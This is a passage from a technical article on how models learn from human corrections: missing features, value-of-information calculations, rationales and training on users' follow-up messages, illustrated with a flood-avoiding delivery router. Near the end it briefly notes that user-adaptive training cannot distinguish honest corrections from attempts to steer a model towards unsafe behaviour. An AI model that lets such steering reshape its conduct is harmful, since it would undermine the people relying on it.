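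Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. Goals built from these features were also more accurate than goals learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But nearly all the participants were men, all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot by instinct might not know what to demonstrate. The researchers also doubt that people could teach something as abstract as comfort this way.

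Feature traces work only if the robot's state contains the information that the missing feature depends on. The 27 numbers for positions included the laptop's position, so the robot could learn about distance from the laptop wherever the laptop was. Without that position, the network could at best learn to avoid one part of the table, much as a router without a flood reading might learn to avoid River Street. Extra inputs can also make training harder. Spurious correlations between positions and angles made it surprisingly difficult to train on both together, so the researchers used one or the other for each feature.

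A later version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a setting in which people teach the robot each feature separately, then show it how to combine them.

### Candidate features from people and language models

A language model can suggest the missing feature and write the code for it. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), does this when a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o first checks whether the robot's existing features can represent the correction. If not, it names a new feature and writes a function to compute it. It can then widen a feature, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter.

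The paper compares FLEX with ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds features, in seven small grid worlds. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, both scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature. When the task also required widening one feature and removing another, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. Asking the language model to make all the changes at once gave erratic scores, from 0.64 to 0.99. Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly better than ALGAE at understanding what they meant.

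FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which according to the paper works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones. The participants all corrected the robot towards preferences the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study mainly tested widely held ones.

Letting a language model write the function also carries a risk. If a driver reports that River Street was flooded, the model can easily suggest a feature named "street under water". But the function has to compute that feature from the router's inputs, and if the closest one is the tide table, the result will be the old proxy under a more convincing name. The company should check which inputs each new function reads.

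Sometimes a feature is on the robot's list, but the demonstrations don't show clearly how much it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β. If someone holds a cup upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at widely varying distances, β is probably high for the cup's angle and low for the distance to the laptop. The laptop may not matter to that person, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations fit both explanations, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

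In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations collected after such a request improved the learned goal by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small but statistically clear gain. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and demonstrations given after people saw the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The researchers always supplied the correct feature name, so this study tested only the request. They tested detection separately in simulation.

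*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar detection to choose which pairs of behaviours to ask a person to compare. Its candidate features can come from engineers, training or a language model. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people use the objects around the robot to show what a correction is about. These approaches make it clearer which known feature or object matters, but the company still needs a way to measure the flood, because it is neither on the router's list of features nor in the data the router receives about its surroundings.

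### What a measurement is worth

The router has only the address and the hour, so it does best by detouring every morning, which adds 10 minutes on average. The driver can see the water and adds an average of 2 minutes. Knowing about the water therefore saves up to 10 − 2 = 8 minutes a trip, or 7 after subtracting a 1-minute check.

In general, the value of learning U before acting is

V(x) = minₐ E[C(a, U) | x] − E[minₐ C(a, U) | x]

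where C(a, U) is the cost of action a when the hidden fact is U. The first term is the cost of the best single choice for everyone with the input x. The second is the average cost if the model can choose after learning U. For a street that floods with probability p, River Street costs 60p minutes on average and the detour costs 10, while a router that knows about the water averages 10p. So

V = min(60p, 10) − 10p

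At p = 0.2, this gives 8 minutes. The value peaks at 8.3 minutes when p is 1/6, where the two routes are equally good on average. A 1-minute check saves more time than it takes, on average, when p is between 2% and 90%. Outside that range, one route is already so likely to be better that the check isn't worth a minute.

An imperfect measurement can still help. Suppose the camera is wrong on 10% of wet mornings and 10% of dry ones. The router detours on the 26% of mornings when the camera shows water, which adds an average of 2.6 minutes per trip. It also drives into the flood on the 2% of mornings when the camera misses one, which adds another 1.2. The total is 3.8 minutes, so the camera still saves 6.2 minutes a trip, minus the time it takes to look.

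A feature can help predict corrections without improving decisions. If one driver takes detours to avoid a former landlord, recording which driver is on duty would help predict those detours, but it wouldn't change the quickest route, so V would be zero. Companies should therefore choose new features by how much they improve decisions, not just by how much they improve the match with the log.

### Deciding case by case

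*Active feature acquisition* makes this calculation separately for each case. The model starts with the free inputs. For each measurement it could buy, it predicts the possible readings, estimates how much they would improve its decision on average, and subtracts the price. It buys the measurement with the highest net value, updates its probabilities, and repeats until no measurement is worth its price.

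Suppose the router has the tide table and floods still follow the tide. At high tide, when the flood risk is 80%, V is 2 minutes, so the check still saves 1 minute. At low tide, V is zero and the router should go straight on.

These calculations depend on accurate probabilities. If flooding stops depending on the tide, a router that still assigns low tide a flood risk of zero will not check on low-tide mornings, so it needs to update its flood rates from what happens to the vans. Choosing measurements one at a time can also miss useful pairs. If a gauge reading matters only when the flood gate is open, it may not be worth obtaining either the reading or the gate's position alone, even though the two together would settle the question.

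Since drivers never check the camera, the company has to give the router the costs and some records that include the measurement. It could collect those records by checking the camera on randomly chosen mornings, including some when the check seems pointless.

The value of a permanent gauge can be calculated similarly, but it depends on what information the router already has. The table assumes 1,250 trips a year and floods that follow the tide.

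| What the router already has | Average minutes without the gauge | Minutes the gauge saves per trip | Hours saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the address and hour | 10 | 8 | 167 |
| A one-minute check | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| The tide table | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| The tide table and the check | 2.25 | 0.25 | 5 |

A company with the tide table might reasonably decide that 10 hours a year doesn't justify a gauge. But part of the gauge's value is insurance against the proxy failing. If the link with the tide broke, the tide rule would average 11.5 minutes, and the gauge would save 9.5 of them.

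### Features that nobody can record

Recording some facts costs more than it saves. A gauge on River Street may pay for itself, but gauges on every street that floods once in ten years won't. For rare floods, it is probably better to rely on a phone call from the first driver to reach the water and to put an expiry date on the resulting exception.

Other facts are private. A driver may avoid an address with four flights of stairs because of a bad knee. The company may have no right to store the diagnosis, and the router only needs "no stairs until June" on that driver's record. Recording what a reason implies, instead of the reason itself, often gives the model enough to act on, but it loses some information. If the knee heals in April, the record won't show that the restriction has ended.

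Tacit knowledge is harder to add because nobody can name the missing field. A veteran driver who can tell from a picture that a street will be slow could rank twenty pictures or score each out of ten. An engineer can then fit a feature to those judgements, as with feature traces, without anyone defining what makes a street look slow. If the veteran also relies on the feel of the steering wheel, the pictures will explain only some of the scores.

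A new field can also fail because people fill it in too late. Suppose the company adds a tick-box for flooding, and drivers tick it after they turn back. The box will match the detours perfectly in the training data, but it will always be empty when the router plans the morning's route. Like the brake light on the dashboard, the box is flawed because it records the driver's action. A useful flood field must contain only what someone knew before the van set off.

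### Old corrections without the new variable

If a company can compute the new feature from input it has kept, it can add the feature to every old record and retrain the model on its old corrections. This is how the robot learns from the push that its original features couldn't explain. Similarly, a company can check its old dashboard pictures for water only if it stored the pictures themselves, not just the number of cars in each. Raw input is therefore worth keeping even when the current model doesn't use most of it.

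If the variable is new, someone else may have recorded it. The delivery log has dates, so the company could match old trips with river levels or the council's road closures. Daily records would miss a ten-minute flood, but they might well explain most of the detours.

The company should mark a value as unknown where no record exists. Suppose it has 1,000 old mornings without a flood reading, 200 of them with detours, and 100 new mornings with a reading, 80 dry and 20 wet. If its software fills the empty fields with "dry", the training data will contain 1,080 mornings marked dry, 200 of them with detours. The router will then learn that drivers avoid a dry River Street 18.5% of the time. With "unknown" as a separate value, it can learn the correct detour rates, which are 0% on dry mornings, 100% on wet ones, and 20% when the reading is unknown.

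The company could also estimate the missing values from the detours. If new records show that streets flood on 20% of mornings, and that drivers detour on all of those mornings and on 5% of the others, the probability that an old detour coincided with a flood is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. Such estimates help show how often each street floods and in which months. But they aren't new evidence that floods cause detours, because the company assumed that when making them.

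After retraining, the company can run the β test again on the old corrections. If the flood was the missing reason, most of the detours that no goal could explain should now fit the goal of saving time. Any that still don't fit, on mornings when the gauge shows a dry street, need another explanation, and asking the driver may be the quickest way to find it.

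## Corrections that come with a stated reason

Suppose a driver's log covers ten working mornings. The driver took the hill road on the two Mondays, when the tide was high, and River Street on the other eight days, when it was low. "Detour at high tide" and "detour on Mondays" fit this log equally well, and the router can't distinguish them until a high tide falls on another weekday. If the driver had typed "high tide" when rejecting River Street, the company wouldn't have to wait for one.

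A *rationale* is a reason that the expert gives with a correction. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) treats it as the answer to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" The argument for collecting rationales is that they rule out rival explanations of a correction, so the model has fewer to choose from and should do better on new cases. This works only if the rationale changes which rule the model learns, that rule is a good one, and the model can apply it in use.

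### How a reason enters training

| Form | What a person provides | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked parts of the input | The driver highlights the tide in the record | The model must become less sure of the detour when the tide is missing, or pays a penalty for using anything else |
| An answer to "which feature mattered?" | The driver picks "tide" from a list | The model learns to predict the answer as well, or trains on extra examples in which the other features change |
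| Free text about a correction | The driver types "the tide was high" | The model learns to produce the text as an extra output |
| Free text about the model's errors | A dispatcher types "often wrong at high tide" | The developer splits the data by this description and gives more weight to the part with more errors |
| A specification | A manager writes down what counts as a good route | Annotators follow it when they judge routes, but the model never receives it |

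Marked input has the longest history. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. An annotator highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about eight or nine per review. For each phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy:

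w · (x − v) · y ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here x is the original review as a list of the words it contains, v is the copy, and w holds the learned weights. The label y is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The margin μ sets how much confidence should fall, and ξ lets the classifier miss that target but adds a penalty when it does.

With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. In a timing test, adding rationales roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. Rationales could still save annotation time overall, because fewer reviews may be needed. A classifier trained on 800 reviews, half of them with rationales, reached 89.2%, slightly better than one trained on 1,600 reviews without any. If adding a rationale doubles the time per review, the smaller set takes as long to label as 1,200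 reviews without rationales.

### A loss function for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use marks in the opposite way. The expert marks the inputs that should *not* matter, and the model pays a penalty for relying on them:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if record n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert marked input d as irrelevant to record n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's predictions would change if that input changed slightly, so the term is large when the model depends on an input the expert marked as irrelevant. The third term discourages large weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the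 second and third terms.

The effect appears in a small router that computes the score aT + bM − 4, where T is 1 at high tide and M is 1 on Mondays, and converts it to a detour probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). In the ten-day log, T and M are always equal, so only the sum a + b affects the fit. If the sum is 8, the router assigns the detour a 98% probability on the two Mondays and 2% on the other days.

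The third term favours an even split, with a and b both 4. The score is then 0 on the first Thursday with a high tide, so the router gives the detour a 50% probability. It does the same on a Monday with a low tide.

Suppose the driver's reason leads the company to mark the weekday as irrelevant. For this router, the second term before multiplying by λ₁ is b²(1 − 2p)² per record, which is about 15 when b is 4 and zero when b is 0. With a large enough λ₁, training moves nearly all the weight to the tide. The router then gives the detour a probability of about 98% on the high-tide Thursday and 2% on the low-tide Monday, while still fitting the original ten mornings as well as before.

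The company can't choose λ₁ by testing on a random part of the same log, because the tide and the weekday coincide there too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. If λ₁ is much larger than that, training gives almost no weight to the right answers, and the model does no better than guessing.

### Whether the reason changes the rule

Ross and colleagues tested this with tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. The switch took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every small batch of training data included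 some of them.

Words can have the same effect. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find the odd one out among objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

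Agents trained on rewards alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature for them. Other agents also had to predict computer-generated sentences that explained each choice in terms of a single feature, such as shape. In the test, where they received no explanations, these agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the others.

In further experiments on finding the odd one out, explanations chosen at random from other rooms gave no benefit, so the content mattered. Giving the agents the explanations as an input didn't help either, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. But a program wrote all these explanations, always consistently. Drivers who type "tide" one day and "water" the next would give a weaker signal.

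Other results suggest that rationales can improve a model for reasons unrelated to their content. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about pictures, and some methods train it to focus on the regions that people marked as important. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) replaced the human marks with random ones and got similar improvements, even when the random marks changed on every pass through the data. The marks evidently acted as a general restraint on the model. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal that found no improvement from using explanations as prediction targets in language tasks.

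Another experiment shows how much a general restraint can achieve. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed people pairs of routes that a simulated off-road robot had taken to a goal. For each of 350 pairs, a person chose the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model then trained on

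L = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg

L_pref is the loss for predicting the choice, and L_reason is the loss for predicting the ticked reasons. L_reg penalises rewards that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next, and doesn't use the reasons. The researchers trained robots with different combinations of these terms and gave the learned reward one of two weights relative to the ordinary task reward. A robot succeeded if it reached the goal without a collision. Three people also compared the robots' routes without knowing which robot had produced them.

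| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Judges' preference, weight 0.1 | Judges' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Regularisation without reasons did at least as well as reasons without regularisation in every column, and it beat the full combination in three of the four. The experiment was small, and many of the differences are within the spread between runs. But the reasons seem to have helped a great deal if you compare only the first two rows, so a company that compared reasons only with plain training could easily credit them with an improvement that a simple penalty would have produced.

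### When removing a rival helps

Removing a rule that a model has learned helps if the rule would fail on new data. Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to pictures of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test, whereas the same network reached 96% in the test on digits without patches. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised the test accuracy to that level.

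Removing a sound rule can do harm. In the experiment with coloured images, the corner rule and the top-row rule were both correct, but the top-row rule was harder to learn, so ruling out the corner rule lowered accuracy when training images were scarce. Marking everything *except* the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 otherwise.

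A relevant variable can also be misleading. Ross and colleagues cite a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Asthma raises the risk, but these patients had received better care, and the model had no data on that care. Penalizing the model for using asthma would push the variable's effect towards zero, which is better than the wrong direction but still incorrect. A highlight can't show whether asthma raises or lowers the risk, so the doctors would have to state it in their reason. In the film-review study, two annotators sometimes highlighted the same phrase to support opposite verdicts.

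### Describing the model's mistakes

People can remove a bad rule without explaining their own decisions. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, show a user pictures that a model classified correctly beside pictures it got wrong, and ask what the wrong ones have in common. For example, the user might type "forest" if the model tends to misclassify water birds in front of trees. The system then works as follows:

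1. A second model, which can compare pictures with text, scores how well each training picture of that class matches the phrase.
2. The system divides these pictures into a matching group, D₁, and a non-matching group, D₂.
3. It retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise max(L(D₁), L(D₂)), the larger of the two groups' average losses.

If the classifier relies on the background, it will do badly on one of the groups and so can't do well on this objective. A single phrase affects thousands of pictures, so nobody has to mark each one.

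Twenty-six non-experts tried this on bird photographs and on portraits that the model had to sort by hair colour. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table compares the retrained models with models trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy on the worst group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% |
| Birds | Clarify | 69.8% | 84.1% |
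| Hair colour | Ordinary training | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Hair colour | Clarify | 83.7% | 93.2% |

The gain for birds was modest and came with a large loss of overall accuracy. Hair colour improved much more, with little loss. But balancing the two hair-colour classes, without any description, had already raised the worst group's accuracy to 65.8%. The Clarify figures are also based on each person's best phrase, which the researchers identified by measuring the worst group's accuracy after retraining. A company that doesn't know which groups its model is least accurate on couldn't choose a phrase this way.

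Lee and colleagues then used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and described 31 weaknesses. One was that the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult pictures from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for mistakes that someone can describe briefly. The second model must also be able to detect what the description refers to in the picture, so a phrase about last month's X-ray would not help.

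### Features the person didn't mention

A preference between two options contains even less detail than a correction. Oprea and Bâra (2026) note in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that one choice between chatbot answers combines judgements of helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gets more detail by asking people which features mattered as well as which option they prefer, and treats the features they don't mention as irrelevant.

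The main example is choosing between mushrooms that differ in six features, including colour, shape and smell. If someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its colour, they should still prefer A if the two mushrooms exchange smells. The method adds a new comparison for every exchange of the unmentioned features. When only one feature matters and the mushrooms differ in all six, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 exchanges, so one answer produces 32 comparisons, including the original.

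The method also asks which mushroom is better on each feature and adds a loss for those answers:

L = (1 − β) · L_examples + β · L_features

A β of 0.5 worked best. In simulations, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning did, especially when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task that used descriptions written by real people, such as a wish for few stops. GPT-4 turned these descriptions into lists of relevant features.

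A study with 36 people confirmed the pattern for mushrooms. The 12 who described the important features were not significantly slower or more frustrated than the 12 who only compared mushrooms, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. The researchers gave every participant the scoring rule, so the study shows that people can describe a rule they have just read, but not that they can identify the reasons behind their own preferences.

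Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant is riskier with drivers. A driver who types "high tide" may not mention that the van was low, because every van that driver uses is low. The company would then teach the router that the van's height makes no difference. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by exchanging only the values that appear in the comparison, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

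### Reasons that only the annotators see

A company can also get more consistent corrections by giving reviewers its reasons beforehand. The reviewers who rejected a chatbot's answers under an unwritten company policy would have been more consistent if the policy had been written down and all of them had read it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested the value of such guidance for people choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Under one condition, annotators saw only the conversation and the answers. Under another, they also saw notes, written by a language model, on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a good answer should offer, and how to judge this case. The full procedure added detailed rules and tools, such as search engines for checking facts.

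The researchers trained a reward model on the labels from each condition and compared its average benchmark score with a starting score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points with the plain labels, 1.1 points with the labels with notes, and 3.2 points with the labels from the full procedure.

The same annotators labelled a different set of answers under each condition, and models trained on these sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The notes' 0.7-point advantage is barely larger than the difference the data alone might cause. The 3.2-point gain is much clearer, but some of it probably came from looking up facts, which gave the annotators new information about which answer was right. The reward model received only the choices, so the guidance could help only by improving the labels.

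### Reasons the model cannot check

In these experiments, most of the reasons concerned features in the model's inputs, such as a colour, a phrase or the distance to an obstacle. The driver's most valuable reason is "the street is under water", but the router plans tomorrow's round from only the address and the hour. If the driver leaves this note for each of 20 detours in 100 mornings, the company knows the reason for every detour, yet the router's best estimate of the chance of a detour tomorrow is still 20%.

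Applying the wrong method to the note may make the router worse. Suppose the router also has the tide table, and floods still follow the tide. The driver mentions water but not the tide, so a method that treats unmentioned inputs as irrelevant would teach the router to ignore the tide. The router would then add at least 10 minutes a trip instead of 2.5. Ruling out unmentioned inputs is safer when the stated reason is itself among the inputs.

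Even so, the company can learn from the note which field to add, and can limit the correction to flooded mornings. Training a model on explanations it won't have later may also improve how it uses the inputs it does have.

An agent can also learn to find a hidden reason by testing. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, only one feature earned rewards in each episode, and the agent couldn't see which. In each of three trials, it could change an object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing an object that was now unique earned a reward. A fourth trial, in which it couldn't change anything, was worth ten times as much. Agents that learned to predict explanations naming the hidden feature also learned to run these experiments and use the results, while agents without explanations never learned the task.

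This is the closest parallel to a router that can ask the depot to check a traffic camera. The driver's notes might help the router learn that the water is worth checking, which it would never learn from copying the detours alone. But the agents also learned from rewards over a very large number of attempts, and the router would need some way to practise too.

### Whether experts know their reasons

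In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often name a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge raises a similar worry about experts who can see the answer but can't identify the clues they used.

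One reply is that a rationale doesn't have to describe what the expert was thinking, because it is meant to help the model with new cases. A driver might turn back from habit and then explain that the street floods at high tide. This misreports the driver's thinking, but it would still improve the model's routes. Another driver might truthfully admit to avoiding a former landlord, but that reason wouldn't help the model make deliveries faster.

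The film reviews support this reply. The reviewers' own ratings had already fixed the verdicts, so the rationales the annotator highlighted explained someone else's judgement, but they still improved the classifier. According to *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010), computer-generated rationales were just as helpful as human ones.

But a rationale, invented or not, helps a model only if it agrees with something outside the expert's account, either the expert's later choices or the outcomes. The driver's false explanation was useful only because floods follow the tide. If a shopper praises the knit of the right-hand stockings, a model that learns to look at the knit will predict the shopper's next choice badly, since every pair has the same knit.

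Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treat rationales as imperfect evidence. They model how an annotator who knows the true rule would choose what to highlight, then infer the rule from the highlights. This method can allow for an annotator who is careless or stops early. It is less suited to the problem Nisbett and Wilson describe, in which the annotator doesn't know the rule.

In most experiments with stated reasons, a program wrote the reasons or the researchers supplied the rule, so these experiments don't test self-reported reasons. Nayak and colleagues did ask people to explain their own choices, but a baseline without reasons did about as well. This is too little evidence to conclude that self-reported reasons are useless, but the case for them is weaker than the results with supplied reasons suggest.

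### A test for the delivery company

The company could ask drivers for a reason with every rejection for several months, then train five routers. One would use the drivers' reasons, and each of the others would test a different explanation for any improvement.

| Comparison router | What it trains on | What it would show if it did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised | The same corrections, with a general penalty instead of reasons | The reasons add nothing beyond a simple restraint |
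| Shuffled | Each driver's reasons, dealt out at random among that driver's corrections | The content of the reasons doesn't matter |
| Observer | Reasons guessed by someone who sees only the log | The company doesn't need to ask the driver |
| More data | No reasons, but extra corrections that took the same time to collect | The drivers' time is better spent elsewhere |

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a similar shuffled comparison for response times, a signal that requires no explanation. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, so the method uses response times to estimate how strongly someone prefers one option. In simulations, it matched ordinary preference learning with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, confirming that it came from the times themselves.

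The test mornings should include high tides on other weekdays and low tides on Mondays, since the two explanations make different predictions on those mornings. The company should also compare delivery times, not just how closely each router's routes match the drivers'.

Drivers could make their reasons easier to check by adding a prediction, such as whether they would have turned back on a Thursday with the same tide. If the tide causes the floods as before, a driver will detour on about 80% of high-tide mornings, whatever the weekday. The chance that such a driver does not detour on three high-tide mornings in a row is 0.8%, so a few high tides on other weekdays would be enough to expose a wrong reason.

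## Reasons available in training but not in use

The company can train the router on drivers' notes about past floods, but no such note exists yet when the router plans tomorrow's round. These notes are *privileged information*, which is available during training but absent when the model is in use.

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced a theory of learning from such information in 2009. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of recent methods for language models, takes from it the rule that the extra information should help a model learn, but the model shouldn't copy it. Vapnik and Vashist use the information only to identify difficult training examples, not to make the final decision. For the router, flood notes could mark the 20 detours on River Street as special cases. Training would then be less likely to tie those detours to the departure time or the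 number of parcels.

### What the learner can see for itself

A model can learn from a better-informed teacher if it can infer the teacher's extra information or do well without it. Robert and Qader cite a driving method called *Learning by Cheating* as a success. One program learns to drive using the exact layout of the scene. A second program, which has only a camera, then imitates the first. This works because the camera image shows the layout that the first program was given.

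Now suppose the teacher also knows that the street round the next corner is flooded, and turns off before reaching it. The camera shows the same dry road as on any other morning. A student that copies the teacher can learn only how often to turn off, so the imitation gap returns. The student could do without the information by driving round the corner slowly and turning back if it sees water, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

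Who drives during training also matters. The student never sees the flooded street if the teacher drives, but if the student drives while the teacher comments, it will sometimes reach the water, where the advice to turn back matches what it sees. It still can't learn the advice to turn off before the corner. A robotics method called RMA, which Robert and Qader also describe, trains the student to estimate the hidden information from its own recent history. That would help a van whose slow progress through one low street suggests water in the next.

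### A language model as its own teacher

*On-policy self-distillation* is a way to train a language model on its own answers, with a better-informed copy of the same model as the teacher. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a question, x, and writes an answer, y, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. A copy of the model receives the same question and some extra text, o, such as a correct solution, the error message from a failed program or the user's next message. The copy writes nothing. It goes through the model's answer and gives each token the probability it would have given it at that point.
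3. The training program compares the two probabilities for each token:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

4. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. It treats the copy's probabilities as fixed targets.

The model receives only x when it is in use. The copy has more information than the model but is no more capable, so the developer doesn't need a larger model as a teacher. Every token also gets its own score, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole answer.

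### Training on what users write next

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as the extra text. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model says yes in a full sentence, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 90%, and the copy that has read the complaint gives it 5%. Then A = log(0.05/0.9) ≈ −2.9, so training makes the comma, and therefore the rest of the sentence, much less likely. If the model gives "YES" a probability of 60% and the copy gives it 70%, A is only 0.15, so training hardly changes the probability of "YES".

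This complaint repeats an instruction from the question. The next person who wants a one-word answer will give a similar instruction, so the model can apply the lesson without a complaint. In another example, the user asks for a formal rewrite of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" get strongly negative scores. That lesson carries over only if other people who ask for such emails also want them formal. When the next message is unrelated, such as a question about 27 × 4, the scores are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

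The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 follow-ups. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection of chats in which users complained or asked for changes. The table gives scores for two of the models, and higher is better.

| Model and training | Quality of answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
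|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Trained on selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Trained on random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Trained on selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Trained to copy the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

Most of the gains were small, and those for the two Olmo models were usually even smaller. Copying the answers made the model much worse (last row), which shows that the benefit came from the follow-ups. Older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had written those answers, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The models in the experiment were therefore rescoring another model's answers, which only approximates the method.

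Kleine Buening and colleagues argue theoretically that the method maximises what the user wants, under assumptions they call idealised. One is that the informed copy treats the follow-up as evidence about which answer came before it. But a complaint about wordiness is most likely after a wordy answer, so under this assumption it would count in favour of the wordy answer. The method probably works because the copy is prompted to use the follow-up as guidance for its answer.

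The router learns much less from a message about the flood. Suppose the driver writes "under water" on wet mornings and "clear" on dry ones, and a copy of the router that has read the message gives the right route a probability of 99%. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues measures the distance from student to teacher in a way that averages log-odds, which on River Street gives 0.2 × 4.6 − 0.8 × 4.6 ≈ −2.8. The router would therefore end up detouring on 6% of mornings. Measuring in the other direction, as the original version of self-distillation does, would give 21%. The router cannot distinguish wet mornings from dry ones in either case.

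### One user's preferences

If a model serves only one person, that person's preference is easier to learn than an event such as a flood, because the preference is the same for every request, much like a company policy that every reviewer applies. Training can store the preference in the model's weights even though no request mentions it.

To test this, Kleine Buening and colleagues had a language model play users with fixed tastes. One user liked summaries that were short, casual and suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a model acting as judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. Training worked at least as well as describing the user's tastes in the prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite tastes after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, it learned three compatible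 preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

Real people would be harder to learn from. The researchers told the simulated users to comment only on their assigned preferences, and the same model played the user and judged the results. If a company pooled the follow-ups of people with opposite tastes, the model would again learn an average. Adapting to each user is also risky, because the method cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

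### References to a solution the model never saw

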